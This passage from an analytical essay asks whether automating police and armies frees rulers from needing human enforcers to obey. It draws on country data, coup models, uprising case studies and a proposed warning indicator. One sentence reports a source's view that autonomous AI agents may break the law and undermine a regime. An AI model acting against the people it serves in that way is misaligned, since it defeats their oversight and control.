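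Russia is also putting more people into drone units. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*, it plans an unmanned systems force of 165,000. That would be about a tenth of its authorized service members. Matlack and Gill cite a target of 1.5 million trained drone operators by 2030.

Russia's authorized headcount rate rose from about 690 to about 1,060 per 100,000 people, which correctly indicates that the war needs many more soldiers. Nobody outside the government can calculate the personnel share reliably, because much of the budget is secret and the regions pay many bonuses. A share based on the published federal budget would probably make Russia look less dependent on people than it is.

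### What the war shows about control at home

Neither country's numbers show how many people its government needs to control its own population. Russia's limit covers the armed forces but not the police or the National Guard, the force that would face protesters. Most of Ukraine's recruits are there to fight an invader. If either government automated its police while its army kept growing, the total number of enforcers could still rise.

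Some of the work that machines take over from soldiers is also irrelevant to policing, since police seldom have to carry ammunition through minefields. Detaining people matters much more to police, and even at the front that still takes soldiers. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports a statement by Ukraine's then defence minister that more than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered over the winter thanks to unmanned systems. A captured Russian quoted by CSIS had seen only drones on the battlefield and first saw Ukrainian soldiers when he surrendered.

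Other obstacles would be smaller in a city. Ukrainian operators face jamming, mines and cratered roads, and drone units must update their software and radios every 6 to 12 weeks as the enemy adapts. Unarmed protesters could cause few of these problems. A government that used drones to watch or attack its own citizens would therefore probably need fewer pilots and technicians per drone, so Ukraine's crew sizes are better treated as an upper estimate for repression at home.

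### South Korea

South Korea's armed forces shrank by 20% in six years, to 450,000, according to a defence ministry document cited in Reuters' *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years* (2025). Voice of Nigeria's *South Korea’s Military Shrinks by 20% Amid Population Decline* puts the force at about 690,000 in the early 2000s and 563,000 in 2019. The ministry attributes the recent fall mainly to the shrinking number of young men. Muzaffar (2025), in *South Korean military faces manpower crisis as birthrate plummets*, reports that the force was 50,000 below the level the ministry considered necessary.

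The conscript pool fell by almost the same proportion, 23%, from 332,000 available 20-year-old men in 2019 to 257,000 in 2022 (송, 2026, *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*). The ministry expects it to fall to 120,000 by 2043.

But the ministry also plans to replace some soldiers with technology. About 22,000 soldiers now guard posts along the border with North Korea. The defence minister wants to cut that to about 6,000 by around 2040, with AI detecting anything suspicious and mobile troops responding, if reviews at each stage show that the system works. The ministry plans to increase its drone fleet about thirtyfold while the total defence workforce, including civilians and standing reserves, falls from 560,000 to 500,000.

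The military will still need people who can use the machines. Career soldiers are to rise from 40% of the active force to 63%, and the "500,000 drone warriors" in AsiaOne's *South Korea to train 500,000 'drone warriors' to counter North Korea* (2026) are ordinary soldiers who will learn to fly drones as part of their training. Some other planned savings come from moving work elsewhere. The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026) reports that the ministry intends to outsource more rear-base security and hand coastal surveillance to the Coast Guard.

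Cuts also predate the current generation of AI. The *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018) from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense set out a plan to reduce the army to about 365,000 soldiers and use advanced weapons to make up for the loss.

South Korea's headcount rate fell by nearly 4% a year between 2019 and 2025, enough to meet the 3% screen from the police data. The cause was fewer births, not automation. The border plan would be a case of automation, but it would remove 16,000 soldiers, less than 4% of the force, and only a separate count of border guards would show it clearly.

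The personnel share of spending would probably not show machines replacing guards either, because more career soldiers on higher salaries could raise it at the same time. The ministry expects staff sergeants to earn about 40 million won a year. Its 2026 budget for the drone-training programme, which includes 11,265 commercial drones, is 33 billion won, about a year's pay for only 825 staff sergeants.

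### Britain and the United States

Britain has adopted a general plan for unmanned forces without announcing a smaller army. RUSI's commentary describes the "20-40-40" mix in the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, in which crewed platforms are the smallest part and reusable drones and expendable weapons make up the rest. The review kept the target of about 73,000 regular soldiers and recommended a small increase when money allowed. Britain's headcount and personnel share had both fallen since 2014, but mostly before the review, so neither fall is evidence that the new mix had replaced anyone.

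In the United States, the army announced in February 2024 that it would cut its planned structure from about 494,000 active-duty posts to 470,000 by 2029. It said the main reasons were that many of the posts were empty and others were left over from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that it was not asking any serving soldiers to leave. The plan also added about 7,500 posts, many of them in units that defend against aircraft and drones. Congress then authorized 442,300 active soldiers for 2025 and 454,000 for 2026. While the army was buying more drones, its planned posts fell by 5% but its authorized number of soldiers rose by 3%.

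## Whether a smaller force leaves rulers less dependent

South Korea's plan to guard its border with about 6,000 soldiers instead of 22,000 would reduce the labour needed, but it may not make the government less dependent on soldiers. The same doubt applies to any fall in headcount. Political scientists who study dictators and their armies have mostly asked which people a ruler cannot do without and what those people would lose if the ruler fell. Their work suggests that a small force can have great power over a ruler, and that a very large one can fail when the ruler needs it most.

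### How many people have to obey

Whether an order succeeds depends on its required enforcers, the people who must obey for it to be carried out. Suppose that n people must all obey, and that each refuses with probability p, whatever the others do. The order then succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the order succeeds about 90% of the time when n is 10, 37% when n is 100 and less than 1% when n is 500. Total headcount does not affect these odds. A ruler with 100,000 soldiers who needs ten of them to fire missiles at a rebellious town will usually succeed, while one with 5,000 police who needs 500 of them to clear a square will almost certainly fail. Dismissing half of the 100,000 soldiers would not change the odds of the missile strike.

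Replacing even a few people can remove an important human check on force, and nuclear weapons are an extreme case. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* raises the question of whether military AI systems can leave room for the kind of human disobedience that helped prevent nuclear war. By the usual account, the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo in 1962 but needed two other officers to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Giving that decision to software would have removed the check and cut the navy's headcount by three at most.

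Real forces can usually absorb some refusals. Suppose instead that an order succeeds as long as no more than a tenth of the people refuse:

| Chance that each person refuses | Success with 10 people | Success with 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 91% | 99% |
| 15% | 54% | 10% |

With this slack, the larger group is more reliable than the smaller one only when refusals are rare. A ruler who cut the required enforcers from 100 to 10 would gain nothing on ordinary days, but would raise the chance of success from 10% to 54% for orders that many people find repugnant.

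Whether enforcers obey also depends on what they expect from each other. Dragu and Lupu (2018), in *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, use a game-theoretic model to argue that once dissent is strong enough, repression becomes a coordination problem. Agents who expect others to disobey will disobey too, and a leader who foresees this is less likely to give the order. Mark Granovetter showed in 1978, using the example of a crowd on the edge of a riot, that small differences between individuals can determine whether such a chain reaction happens. In a police version, one officer out of 100 refuses unprompted, another refuses after seeing one refusal, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99, so all 100 refuse. If a machine replaces the officer who would have refused unprompted, the headcount falls by only 1%, but the other 99 officers all obey.

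### Why a small guard can ask for more

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow one, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) describes the version that dictators face at home. Police and security agencies handle everyday repression but cannot put down an uprising of tens of thousands of people, so soldiers are the last resort. The more a dictator relies on the army, the more it can demand. In Cuba, where the army had become indispensable for keeping order, President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill in 1936 expanding its role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, had Congress impeach him.

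Tunisia's presidents kept the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics, and relied on the police. Svolik sees this as a deliberate choice to accept some danger from the public in return for control over the soldiers. It worked for decades, until the uprising that began in 2010 overwhelmed the police. President Ben Ali then turned to the army, but its chief of staff refused to help. Tunisia's low military headcount was an accurate sign that the army had little influence in normal times, but Ben Ali still needed the army in the crisis.

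Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, argues that military intervention in politics is most likely when the threat from the masses is at an intermediate level, and supports this with data on many countries. The ruler concedes whatever the army wants when the threat is extreme, and the army has no leverage when it is low, but in between, each side tests how far the other will go. If machines took over part of the army's role in repression, a ruler who had depended heavily on soldiers could therefore move into this middle range, and the risk of a coup would rise before it fell.

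McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, think that the usual statement of the dilemma is flawed, because plotters who seize power inherit the ruler's enemies. In their model a general with military resources m beats an opponent with resources k with probability m/(m + k), if the general is of average competence. A loyal general who defeats an outside threat T receives a benefit b. A general who rebels must beat the ruler's own defences, which have size 1, and then beat the threat as well, for a benefit of 1. A coup costs c. The general stays loyal if

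m/(m + T) × [m/(m + 1) − b] ≤ c

If m = 3, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2, the left side is 0.34 when the threat is small (T = 1), and the general rebels. When the threat is large (T = 6), the left side is 0.15 and the general stays loyal. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that rulers who know how serious a threat is can always keep their armies loyal, though sometimes by making them less effective. Coups come from generals knowing more about the threat than the ruler does.

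The model does not include the number of soldiers. A small guard with excellent equipment can have the same m as a mass army, so it matters more who commands the machines. If the machines strengthen the ruler's personal defences from 1 to 4, the left side falls from 0.34 to 0.10 even with the small threat, and the general has no reason to rebel. If the machines go to the general and raise m from 3 to 9, the left side rises to 0.54.

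The number of soldiers does matter in Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, where a smaller force makes each member more expensive. Soldiers who seize power tax the country as heavily as they can and share the proceeds, so a smaller force means a larger prize for each. To prevent a coup, the ruling elite must pay each soldier

w = β × [γ × w_M + (1 − γ) × a]

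Here w_M is a soldier's income under military rule, a is an ordinary worker's income in a democracy (including public services), γ is the chance that a coup succeeds, and β is the weight people put on next year's income compared with this year's. The model allows only one army size, but the formula also shows what would happen at other sizes. The illustration below assumes that taxes can raise at most 30% of output, β is 0.95, γ is 0.3, a is 0.6 times average income, and workers who could become soldiers produce half the average.

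| Soldiers as share of population | Income per soldier after a coup | Pay needed for loyalty | Total pay, share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 times average | 4.6 times average | 9.3% |
| 1% | 30 times average | 8.9 times average | 8.9% |
| 0.5% | 60 times average | 17.5 times average | 8.7% |

The pay levels are unrealistic because successful plotters in the model get the whole tax revenue, but the pattern is more useful. Cutting the force by three quarters saves only about 6% of the pay bill, because the elite is paying mainly for loyalty, and the pay needed to secure it depends on how much plotters stand to gain. This assumes that the smaller force is just as likely to succeed in a coup. If halving the force from 2% to 1% also halved its chance of success, total pay would fall by roughly half, to 4.7% of output. Good weapons under the soldiers' own control would keep the chance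 of success up.

A ruler who plans to replace soldiers also has trouble making promises they will believe. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a new democracy with a strong army may be unable to prevent a coup, because soldiers expect it to disband them and so discount its promises. With the figures above and an army of 2%, the government would have to offer about 81 times average income in its first year, but taxes could pay at most 15 times. McMahon and Slantchev object that no government can disband an army overnight, so the continuing threat of a coup gives it a reason to keep paying. But soldiers who see a ruler buying their replacements have similar reasons for distrust. Their incentive to attempt a coup may be greatest shortly before the headcount starts to fall.

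### The people who run and supply the machines

Automation also changes who the ruler depends on. One Ukrainian unit assigns five bombers to one pilot, so a raid needs fewer people, but that pilot decides whether all five bombs fall. A ruler with such a unit would need fewer pilots to agree but would lose more if one refused.

Rulers may also depend on AI suppliers, whose staff don't appear in police and military headcounts or personnel spending. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies govern the AI they use internally, warns that governments could become dependent on advanced AI for critical operations, which would shift political power to the companies or individuals controlling it. A company that can withhold updates or switch off access has some of the leverage of a regiment that can refuse to deploy. Its leverage is weaker if the ruler can change suppliers, and it may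 be stronger if the company answers to a foreign government.

Those who run surveillance systems have another source of power. Dragu and Przeworski (2018) argue in *Preventive Repression* that agencies that stop opponents from organizing can use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense and to enrich themselves. One remedy is to have rival agencies check each other, as in China, but this requires extra staff.

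Technical staff may also be less loyal than guards. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact and therefore have little reason to save the ruler. On this account, they are reliable only when a radical movement threatens the whole elite. Drone engineers and data analysts have even better prospects after a regime falls, since any later government or employer could use their skills.

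Sources disagree about how far machines would obey a ruler. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a possible robot force that would follow a dictator's orders with total loyalty. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian states rely on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which AI agents can only simulate, and that autonomous agents may break the law and undermine the regime. The lack of real loyalty seems a weak objection, because a ruler needs only obedience, but unreliable obedience would be a serious problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also notes that a cyber-attack could let an attacker take control of such a force, so a ruler would still need people to secure its software.

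### What happens when rulers call in the army

The best evidence on whether armies obey rulers comes from uprisings. In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) studied 40 "dictator's endgames" between 1946 and 2014, in which largely peaceful protesters demanded a new leader or regime and the police failed to stop them. The army used large-scale violence in 19 cases, shifted its loyalty in 15, often by staying in barracks, and staged a coup in 6.

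An obedient army improved a ruler's chances of staying in power but did not guarantee it. In their table, the leader was still in office a year later in 7 of the 19 cases where the army repressed the protest, compared with 2 of the 21 where it did not. Several of the leaders who fell despite repression had lost the support of their own colleagues. In Poland in 1970, soldiers and police crushed a shipyard workers' revolt, and the Politburo then removed the party leader.

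These 40 cases can't show how often armies in general would obey. Croissant and colleagues started from 79 campaigns and removed those that met little repression, because they assumed that a dictator calls in the army only after the police have failed. The data therefore leave out regimes whose police coped, and automated policing would make such regimes more common. If machines let the police contain larger crowds, a ruler would need the army less often, but the army's headcount might not change.

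In their later book *Dictators' endgames*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer-Engler (2024) use statistics and case studies of the same 40 episodes and attribute the different responses to military leaders' strategic calculations. On this account a handful of commanders make the decision, although soldiers below them can still refuse. In Venezuela in 1958, part of the army repressed the protests, but mutinies and defections then drove out the dictator.

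### Personal control over the security forces

Rulers can raise the odds of obedience without changing the size of the force. Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, measure how far a dictator has done so. They combine five yes-or-no indicators into one score for each year with a statistical model:

- whether the dictator has created paramilitary forces that are personally loyal
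- whether the dictator directly controls the security apparatus
- whether the dictator has discretion over appointments to high military office
- whether the dictator promotes officers for personal loyalty
- whether the dictator purges officers for lack of it

The data cover 279 regimes in 117 countries from 1946 to 2010, and the main tests adjust for lasting differences between regimes. Mass nonviolent uprisings began in 3.8% of years. When personal control was one standard deviation higher, the chance of one beginning in a given year was 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points lower, a large difference relative to that rate. In 181 uprisings, regimes with more personal control increased repression more, mainly in the first year, and the difference faded to about zero by the fifth.

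Personal control also made a transition to democracy less likely, by about 2 percentage points a year in most models and about 1 point in the strictest. The larger estimate looks exaggerated, because transitions happened in only about 2% of years. Dictators who were already secure may also have found it easier to pack their forces with loyalists, and no test on historical data can fully rule that out.

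None of the five indicators measures size. A dictator could double the loyalty score without changing the payroll, or add a guard unit and raise both. Chin and colleagues also find that personalized forces are more likely to suffer defections when protest breaks out. Favoured units stay loyal and neglected ones defect, as happened in Libya, Syria and Yemen in 2011. Judging by headcount, a dictator with a loyal core may therefore seem as dependent on the whole army as before, but he may need only the core to carry out a massacre. Chin and colleagues quote a former mercenary from a unit under one of Muammar Gaddafi's sons, who recalled that killing three or four people at the front of a crowd made everyone run.

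### Secret police and the Stasi

Greitens (2013), in *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism*, explains why rulers have found it hard to protect themselves from both coups and popular unrest. A ruler who fears a coup divides the security forces into rival agencies and recruits them from a narrow group, while one who fears the public needs a single organization with informers throughout society. Greitens used archives and more than 140 interviews to study this choice in Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea, and compared these cases with North Korea and China. The divided, exclusive forces were more violent, partly because they knew too little to single out opponents early. Taiwan's government killed thousands in the early years of its "White Terror" but executed almost nobody in the last two decades of authoritarian rule, when surveillance had replaced much of the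 violence.

The trade-off between loyalty and information forced some rulers to recruit widely, because information came from people. Cameras, phone records and software that analyzes them could weaken this trade-off by giving a narrow, loyal agency information that only a broad one could once collect. The ruler would then depend on a smaller part of society, even if the agency employed as many people as before.

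East Germany had the kind of security organization that Greitens associates with fear of the public. Relative to population, the Stasi had about twice as many full-time employees as the median country in the 2010 audit had police, and East Germany also had ordinary police. On 8 October 1989, as protests spread, party leader Erich Honecker and Stasi head Erich Mielke ordered mass arrests under a plan for a state of emergency. According to *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024), local Stasi offices ignored the order. The army stayed in its barracks, and Honecker was out of office within two weeks.

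Dragu and Gieczewski use the case to argue that spending and headcount are poor measures of repressive capacity. In their model the ruler gives the security service a budget B, and the service spends part of it, S, on protecting the regime and keeps the rest. If the service is moderately or highly committed, it chooses

S = B/2 − (1 − g)/(2qg)

where q is its competence and g is the share of its members' wealth that they would lose if the regime fell. With a budget of 0.8 and a competence of 0.9, a service with g = 0.9 spends 42% of its money on protection. At g = 0.6 it spends 4%. Rulers in the model respond to worse corruption by raising the budget, so a bigger budget can accompany a weaker regime.

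Causes other than corruption could also explain October 1989. Stasi officers could see that Moscow was unlikely to send troops, and each office had reason to doubt that the others would act, as Dragu and Lupu describe. One episode is not enough to separate these causes. A failure to repress may also be the ruler's choice rather than defection. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2016) notes that governments with well-funded and reliable forces have sometimes suddenly allowed protest, and models this as such a choice, though in East Germany the leaders did order repression.

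The Stasi's size was less misleading about how much the leadership depended on it than about how strong it was. The leadership needed local offices across the country to make thousands of arrests, and the plan failed when those offices did nothing. The offices employed a great many people, so the large payroll did reflect a large number of people whose cooperation mattered.

### Foreign recruits and ethnically selected units

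Some rulers reduce their dependence on citizens by using foreign troops and police. In 2011, when protests threatened Bahrain's monarchy, 1,200 Saudi troops helped save it, as Svolik recounts. These troops, about 100 for every 100,000 residents of Bahrain, never appeared in its headcount. Bahrain has also long recruited police abroad, notably in Pakistan. Its police headcount rate in the 2010 audit was about six times the median, so using headcount to measure reliance on citizens would have placed its rulers among the most constrained in the world.

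If the invented country with 36,000 police replaces 12,000 officers with foreigners on the same pay, its rate of citizen officers falls to 200. The two published measures don't show this change, because the headcount rate stays at 300 and the personnel share at 75%.

Selecting by ethnicity, tribe or home town has a similar effect. Svolik's examples include Saddam Hussein's recruitment of his security services overwhelmingly from Tikrit, Jordan's preference for Transjordanians over Palestinians, and the Assad family's reliance on Alawis in Syria. Such recruits often expect to lose everything if the ruler falls. After the uprisings of 1991, Hussein created a Special Republican Guard under one of his sons and gave the wider Republican Guard better equipment and training than the regular army. Chin and colleagues credit such units with defending the regime through repeated revolts until the American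 invasion of 2003. But a force recruited from one group learns little about the others.

A loyal minority can't always keep the rest of an army fighting. Alawi officers held the Syrian regime together for more than a decade of civil war. But in late 2024 much of its army stopped fighting, and the regime collapsed within two weeks after rebels launched an offensive.

The ruler still depends on such units, but guards who have nowhere else to go cannot credibly threaten to leave, so they have less bargaining power than volunteers with other job offers. They may still demand a lot for staying, and they can still stage a coup. The ruler does, however, lose a reason to consider the rest of the population, a restraint that Kulveit and colleagues connect with whom the forces recruit.

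### How much the two measures can still show

Rulers cannot depend on more enforcers than they have, so a complete headcount sets an upper limit on the number they need. This makes very large falls informative. If the invented country cut its police from 36,000 to 1,500, and no foreign troops, contractors or informers filled the gap, no order could still depend on 2,000 officers. A cut to 32,400 would be almost no evidence of lower dependence, because an order that needed 2,000 officers before would still need them.

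Headcount also follows dependence more closely for some kinds of coercion than for others. Checkpoints, curfews and mass detention need many people in many places for months, as the recruitment in Xinjiang showed. A missile strike, the arrest of a few opposition leaders or a volley into a crowd may need only a few dozen people. Machines could first replace the people who carry out these brief, violent orders, while people continued to do the routine work and most of the payroll remained.

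The personnel share might show dependence that headcount misses. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right about the price of loyalty, a shrinking guard with real power over its ruler should become much better paid, and the share could hold up as the numbers fall. The French reform also combined fewer people with higher pay, but there the reason was that the army had to compete for volunteers. In both cases the people who remain have leverage, so the combination is a sign that rulers still depend on them.

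Low pay is harder to interpret because it could mean either that machines have made enforcers easy to replace or that the ruler has found recruits with no better options. Telling these apart requires knowing where recruits come from, and governments that pick their guards by tribe or nationality have little reason to publish that information.

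## Combining the measures into a warning sign

No government publishes the number of people who must obey before it can use force. The best substitute available from published data is to follow one country for about ten years and see whether the number of enforcers falls while spending on equipment and systems rises and the state keeps its coercive reach.

### Following one country

To illustrate the steps, suppose that six years pass in the invented country of 12 million people, its population stays the same, and all sums are in constant prices.

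| | Start | Six years later |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 36,000 | 28,000 |
| Interior guard | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Soldiers | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| All enforcers per 100,000 people | 600 | 567 |
| Police budget | $2.4bn | $2.5bn |
| Police personnel spending | $1.8bn | $1.68bn |
| Police personnel share | 75% | 67% |

The first step is to count each force separately and then add the counts. The police lost 22% of their officers, but half of the lost posts reappeared in the interior guard. The total fell by less than 6%, or about 1% a year, which is within the ordinary variation of police numbers.

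The second step is to rebuild the personnel share from the country's own budget, because international sources seldom break down their totals. SIPRI's *A Practical Guide to State Participation in the UN Report* reports that fewer than 50 states a year have recently reported their military spending to the UN, although most publish information at home. SIPRI keeps an archive of these national documents, and its *Compendium of examples to A Practical Guide to State Participation* (2022) shows how to fill in the UN form from them, using Afghanistan's 2021 budget as one example. An analyst should also look for spending on cameras in city budgets and on guards under purchased services.

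The third step is to correct the police personnel share for pay and the total budget, using the identity that links them to the share. The share fell by 11 log points. Falling headcount lowered it by 25, higher pay per officer raised it by 18, and the larger budget lowered it by 4. Removing the pay and budget effects leaves only the headcount effect, so the corrected share adds no information beyond the headcount. The share's components are more useful. Pay per officer rose by 20%, which matters if civilian pay rose by less, and police spending on everything except personnel rose by 37%.

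The last step is to check coercive reach, for which the data are worst. Arrest counts are the obvious measure. Schroeder (2010), in *Measuring Security Sector Governance*, a survey of indicators for the Geneva research centre DCAF, warns that figures for arrests and convictions may reflect police activity more than crime. This makes them less reliable for measuring crime, but police activity is close to what an analyst of coercion wants to measure.

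Effective surveillance can also make arrests and protests rarer. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, a recent paper describes how Russian police used Sfera, the Moscow metro's facial recognition system, to identify people who had joined earlier protests and arrest them before planned ones. Someone counting protests might conclude that the police had less to do. The weather test from the Chinese study of police AI avoids part of this problem, because it measures how much unrest follows weather that usually brings people out. But it needs good local records of protest, and it can't show whether people stay home out of fear or contentment. Few police forces publish how much ground their patrols cover.

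In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a study for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Kool and Sweijs (2020) come closest to separating a security sector's potential ability, meaning its money, people, equipment and intelligence, from its actual ability to keep a monopoly on force. They use UNODC's survey as a proxy for potential ability and the Bertelsmann Transformation Index, a set of expert ratings, as a proxy for actual ability. A state that was replacing its enforcers might lose potential ability, as measured by staff, while keeping its actual ability. But Kool and Sweijs give each of their 82 countries one score for ability, which would hide that difference.

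The indicator would be positive if enforcers per head fell by more than the country's normal variation over at least five years, and if four other things were also true:

- The government abolished the posts and did not merely fail to fill them.
- Pay per enforcer did not outpace civilian pay.
- Spending on equipment and systems rose.
- Coercive reach stayed the same or grew.

The invented country would not qualify, although a fifth of its police have gone.

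### A test on NATO members

NATO's June 2025 tables show how much the extra conditions help. We can safely assume that none of the 31 members with armed forces had stopped needing soldiers by 2024, so any member that meets the conditions is a false alarm. Each member's real personnel spending is its defence spending in 2021 prices multiplied by the share that goes to personnel.

| Change from 2014 to 2024 | Members that fit |
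|---|---|
| Personnel share fell | 31 |
| Number of service members also fell | 13 |
| Real personnel spending also fell | 4 |

The four are Belgium, Finland, Montenegro and the United States, and the American series contains two apparent changes of classification. Requiring a higher equipment share would not remove any of the four. Belgium's force shrank from 30,500 service members to 21,300 because of a wave of retirements, and the government has been trying to refill the ranks. Yet its figures look the most like those of a country replacing soldiers with machines, because its budget grew by 56% in real terms and the equipment share rose from 3.5% to 15.2%. Only comparing authorized posts with filled ones would have revealed the shortage.

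Four false alarms out of 31 is a rate of 13%. Nobody can measure what share of true cases the indicator would catch, because there is no confirmed case to test it on.

### Why a single score would hide the change

A natural next step would be to merge everything into one index. The Global Militarisation Index, which the Bonn research institute bicc has published since 2003, shows what goes wrong. As von Boemcken, Mutschler and colleagues (2023), in *Global Militarisation Index Codebook*, explain, it combines six indicators, with these weights:

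| Indicator | Weight |
|---|---|
| Military spending relative to GDP | 5 |
| Military spending relative to health spending | 3 |
| Soldiers and paramilitaries relative to population | 4 |
| Reservists relative to population | 2 |
| Soldiers and paramilitaries relative to physicians | 2 |
| Heavy weapons relative to population | 4 |

Personnel and weapons both raise the score, so replacing one with the other can leave it unchanged, and anyone watching only the score would miss the change. Germany scored 85 for 2022, with 183,150 soldiers and 3,600 heavy weapons. By the codebook's formula, halving the number of soldiers, a loss of more than 90,000, would lower the score by only about 2.5 points, and buying about 700 more heavy weapons would bring it back to 85.

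Since 2022 the weapons count has included medium and heavy armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle before diving onto a target. It still leaves out light drones, and it also leaves out surveillance software, which a ruler might use against the public.

Under the codebook's rules for missing data, if a government stops publishing one of the smaller figures, such as its number of reservists, the index eventually scores that figure as zero, and the country appears less militarized. The index leaves out North Korea altogether, though bicc thinks that country is probably the most heavily militarized in the world. A measure meant to detect automation should treat a government that stops publishing as a reason for concern. The codebook also mentions shadow armies, soldiers who exist only on paper so that somebody can pocket their pay. Removing them from the rolls would lower a headcount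 without reducing the number of real enforcers.

The latest edition gives two more reasons to read the components separately. In *Global Militarisation Index 2025*, von Boemcken, Baripoglu and colleagues find that spending drives high scores in most countries and that personnel plays a minor part. They interpret Armenia's planned troop cut as a move from conscripts to professionals, but they base this on Armenian politics, not the score. Haiti ranks last of 151 countries because its state has nearly lost the capacity to keep order.

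Schroeder found in 2010 that no index was devoted to how states govern their security sectors, and that indicators borrowed from other fields show trends but not their causes. She recommends grouping crime indicators that bear on the same objective into "baskets", since each is ambiguous by itself. The same approach suits headcounts, so an analyst should compare the series side by side and look for a combined pattern.

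### Signs that could appear earlier

Headcounts react late, because governments rarely dismiss enforcers. Several other signs could change years earlier.

The mix of new hires is one of these measures. The desk jobs that the Chinese study found growing may disappear from job adverts next, and patrol jobs may follow. A drop in adverts for both, without a budget cut, would be stronger evidence than a drop in either alone. Many police forces advertise openly, so researchers can count the adverts. A government could make this count unreliable by recruiting through auxiliary forces or private firms, or by no longer advertising.

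Procurement contracts appear before the equipment does. The European Union publishes large public tenders in one database, and Chinese local governments publish many of theirs. But a purchase is weak evidence that a machine has replaced anyone. Lawfare describes a patrol robot used by New York and about a dozen other police departments. Police officers had to accompany New York's robot during its trial, and the city withdrew it after a few months. The most informative contracts specify how many staff the system needs or which posts it will replace. Governments can hide such contracts by classifying them or by buying through a transport department.

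Rules on the use of force, found in statutes, police manuals and military directives, may give the clearest early warning because they have to change before machines can lawfully take over the last human tasks. In late 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed itself about a week later after protests. Humans would have operated those robots, so letting a machine decide when to kill would be a much larger step. A government can also keep a rule requiring human approval but make the approval a formality. To check for this, inspectors would need logs of how long operators took over each decision and how often they refused.

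The ratio of operators to machines comes closest to measuring how many human enforcers a ruler needs. Lawfare argues that AI law enforcement concentrates power in fewer hands, and this ratio shows by how much. Training courses, unit staffing tables and manufacturers' manuals sometimes give it. The count should cover the whole crew, since five bombers flown by one pilot can still need a team of eleven. Manufacturers have a reason to understate the crew, and armies can keep technicians out of the count by moving them onto a contractor's payroll.

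Recruitment from abroad is a sign that a ruler depends less on citizens, even if no machines replace people. Headcounts and personnel spending both miss this change. Nationality rules for police jobs are often public, and recruiters for foreign forces have to advertise somewhere. But a ruler could hide the practice by granting recruits citizenship when they enlist.

### What a positive reading would mean

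Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of states are coming to need fewer enforcers, and that the indicator is positive in 60% of those states and 25% of the rest. Out of 200 states, ten are true cases, and six of them give a positive reading. About 48 of the other 190 also do. A state with a positive reading therefore has about a 6 in 54 chance, or 11%, of being a true case.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in odds form. The starting odds are 1 to 19. The reading is 60/25, or 2.4, times as likely in true cases as in others, which raises the odds to 2.4 to 19. Reaching even odds would take evidence 19 times as likely in true cases as in others. An independent second sign four times as likely in true cases would raise the odds to 9.6 to 19, a probability of about 34%.

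The answer depends heavily on how common true cases are:

| True cases among states | After the indicator | After a second sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 11% | 34% |
| 20% | 38% | 71% |

The proportion may well rise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that military leaders will inevitably conclude that AI systems should replace human operators, because rejecting a better system may look irresponsible. If the proportion does rise, the same reading would deserve more weight in 2035 than it does now.

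Stricter conditions have limited benefit because they also miss more true cases. With the 13% false-alarm rate from the NATO test, about 20% of positive readings would be correct if the test still caught 60% of true cases, but only about 14% if it caught 40%.

The second sign is also unlikely to be fully independent of the first. A shortage of recruits both shrinks a force and prompts the government to buy robots, so a country where falling headcount is a false alarm is more likely than most to have suspicious contracts too. If, once headcount had fallen, the contracts were only twice as likely in true cases as in false alarms, the two signs together would give a probability of 20%, not 34%. Changes to the rules on force are therefore a more valuable sign, since a recruiting shortage does not by itself lead a government to let machines shoot.

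A negative reading is weak reassurance. It lowers the probability only from 5% to 2.7%.

### Slow data and fast deployment

Military totals are available fairly quickly. SIPRI published its figures for 2025 in April 2026, and NATO published estimates for 2026 that July. These early figures are less reliable because governments revise them. In June 2025, NATO's tables listed 463,700 service members for Türkiye in 2023, more than in 2014. By March 2026, the 2023 figure was 365,300, fewer than in 2014.

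Police data come out more slowly. Europe's detailed national accounts take eleven months to appear, and Eurostat's 2025 overview of police numbers stopped at 2023. The 2025 edition of the Global Militarisation Index came out in 2026 and used military spending for 2024. Where newer figures are missing, its publisher, bicc, carries old ones forward for up to three years, so a country's number of soldiers can appear constant when there is no new count.

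Ukraine's ground-robot missions, by contrast, doubled about every four months between January and August 2026. At that pace, they would increase eightfold in a year.

Faster publication would solve only part of the problem. The Home Office already publishes police numbers for England and Wales twice a year. But a gradual decline takes about five years to stand out from normal variation, so one that began in 2027 would not be clear until around 2032, even if every figure were published immediately. A cut of 10% a year would stand out after about two years, when the force would already have lost nearly a fifth of its staff.

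### Whether to track the numbers anyway

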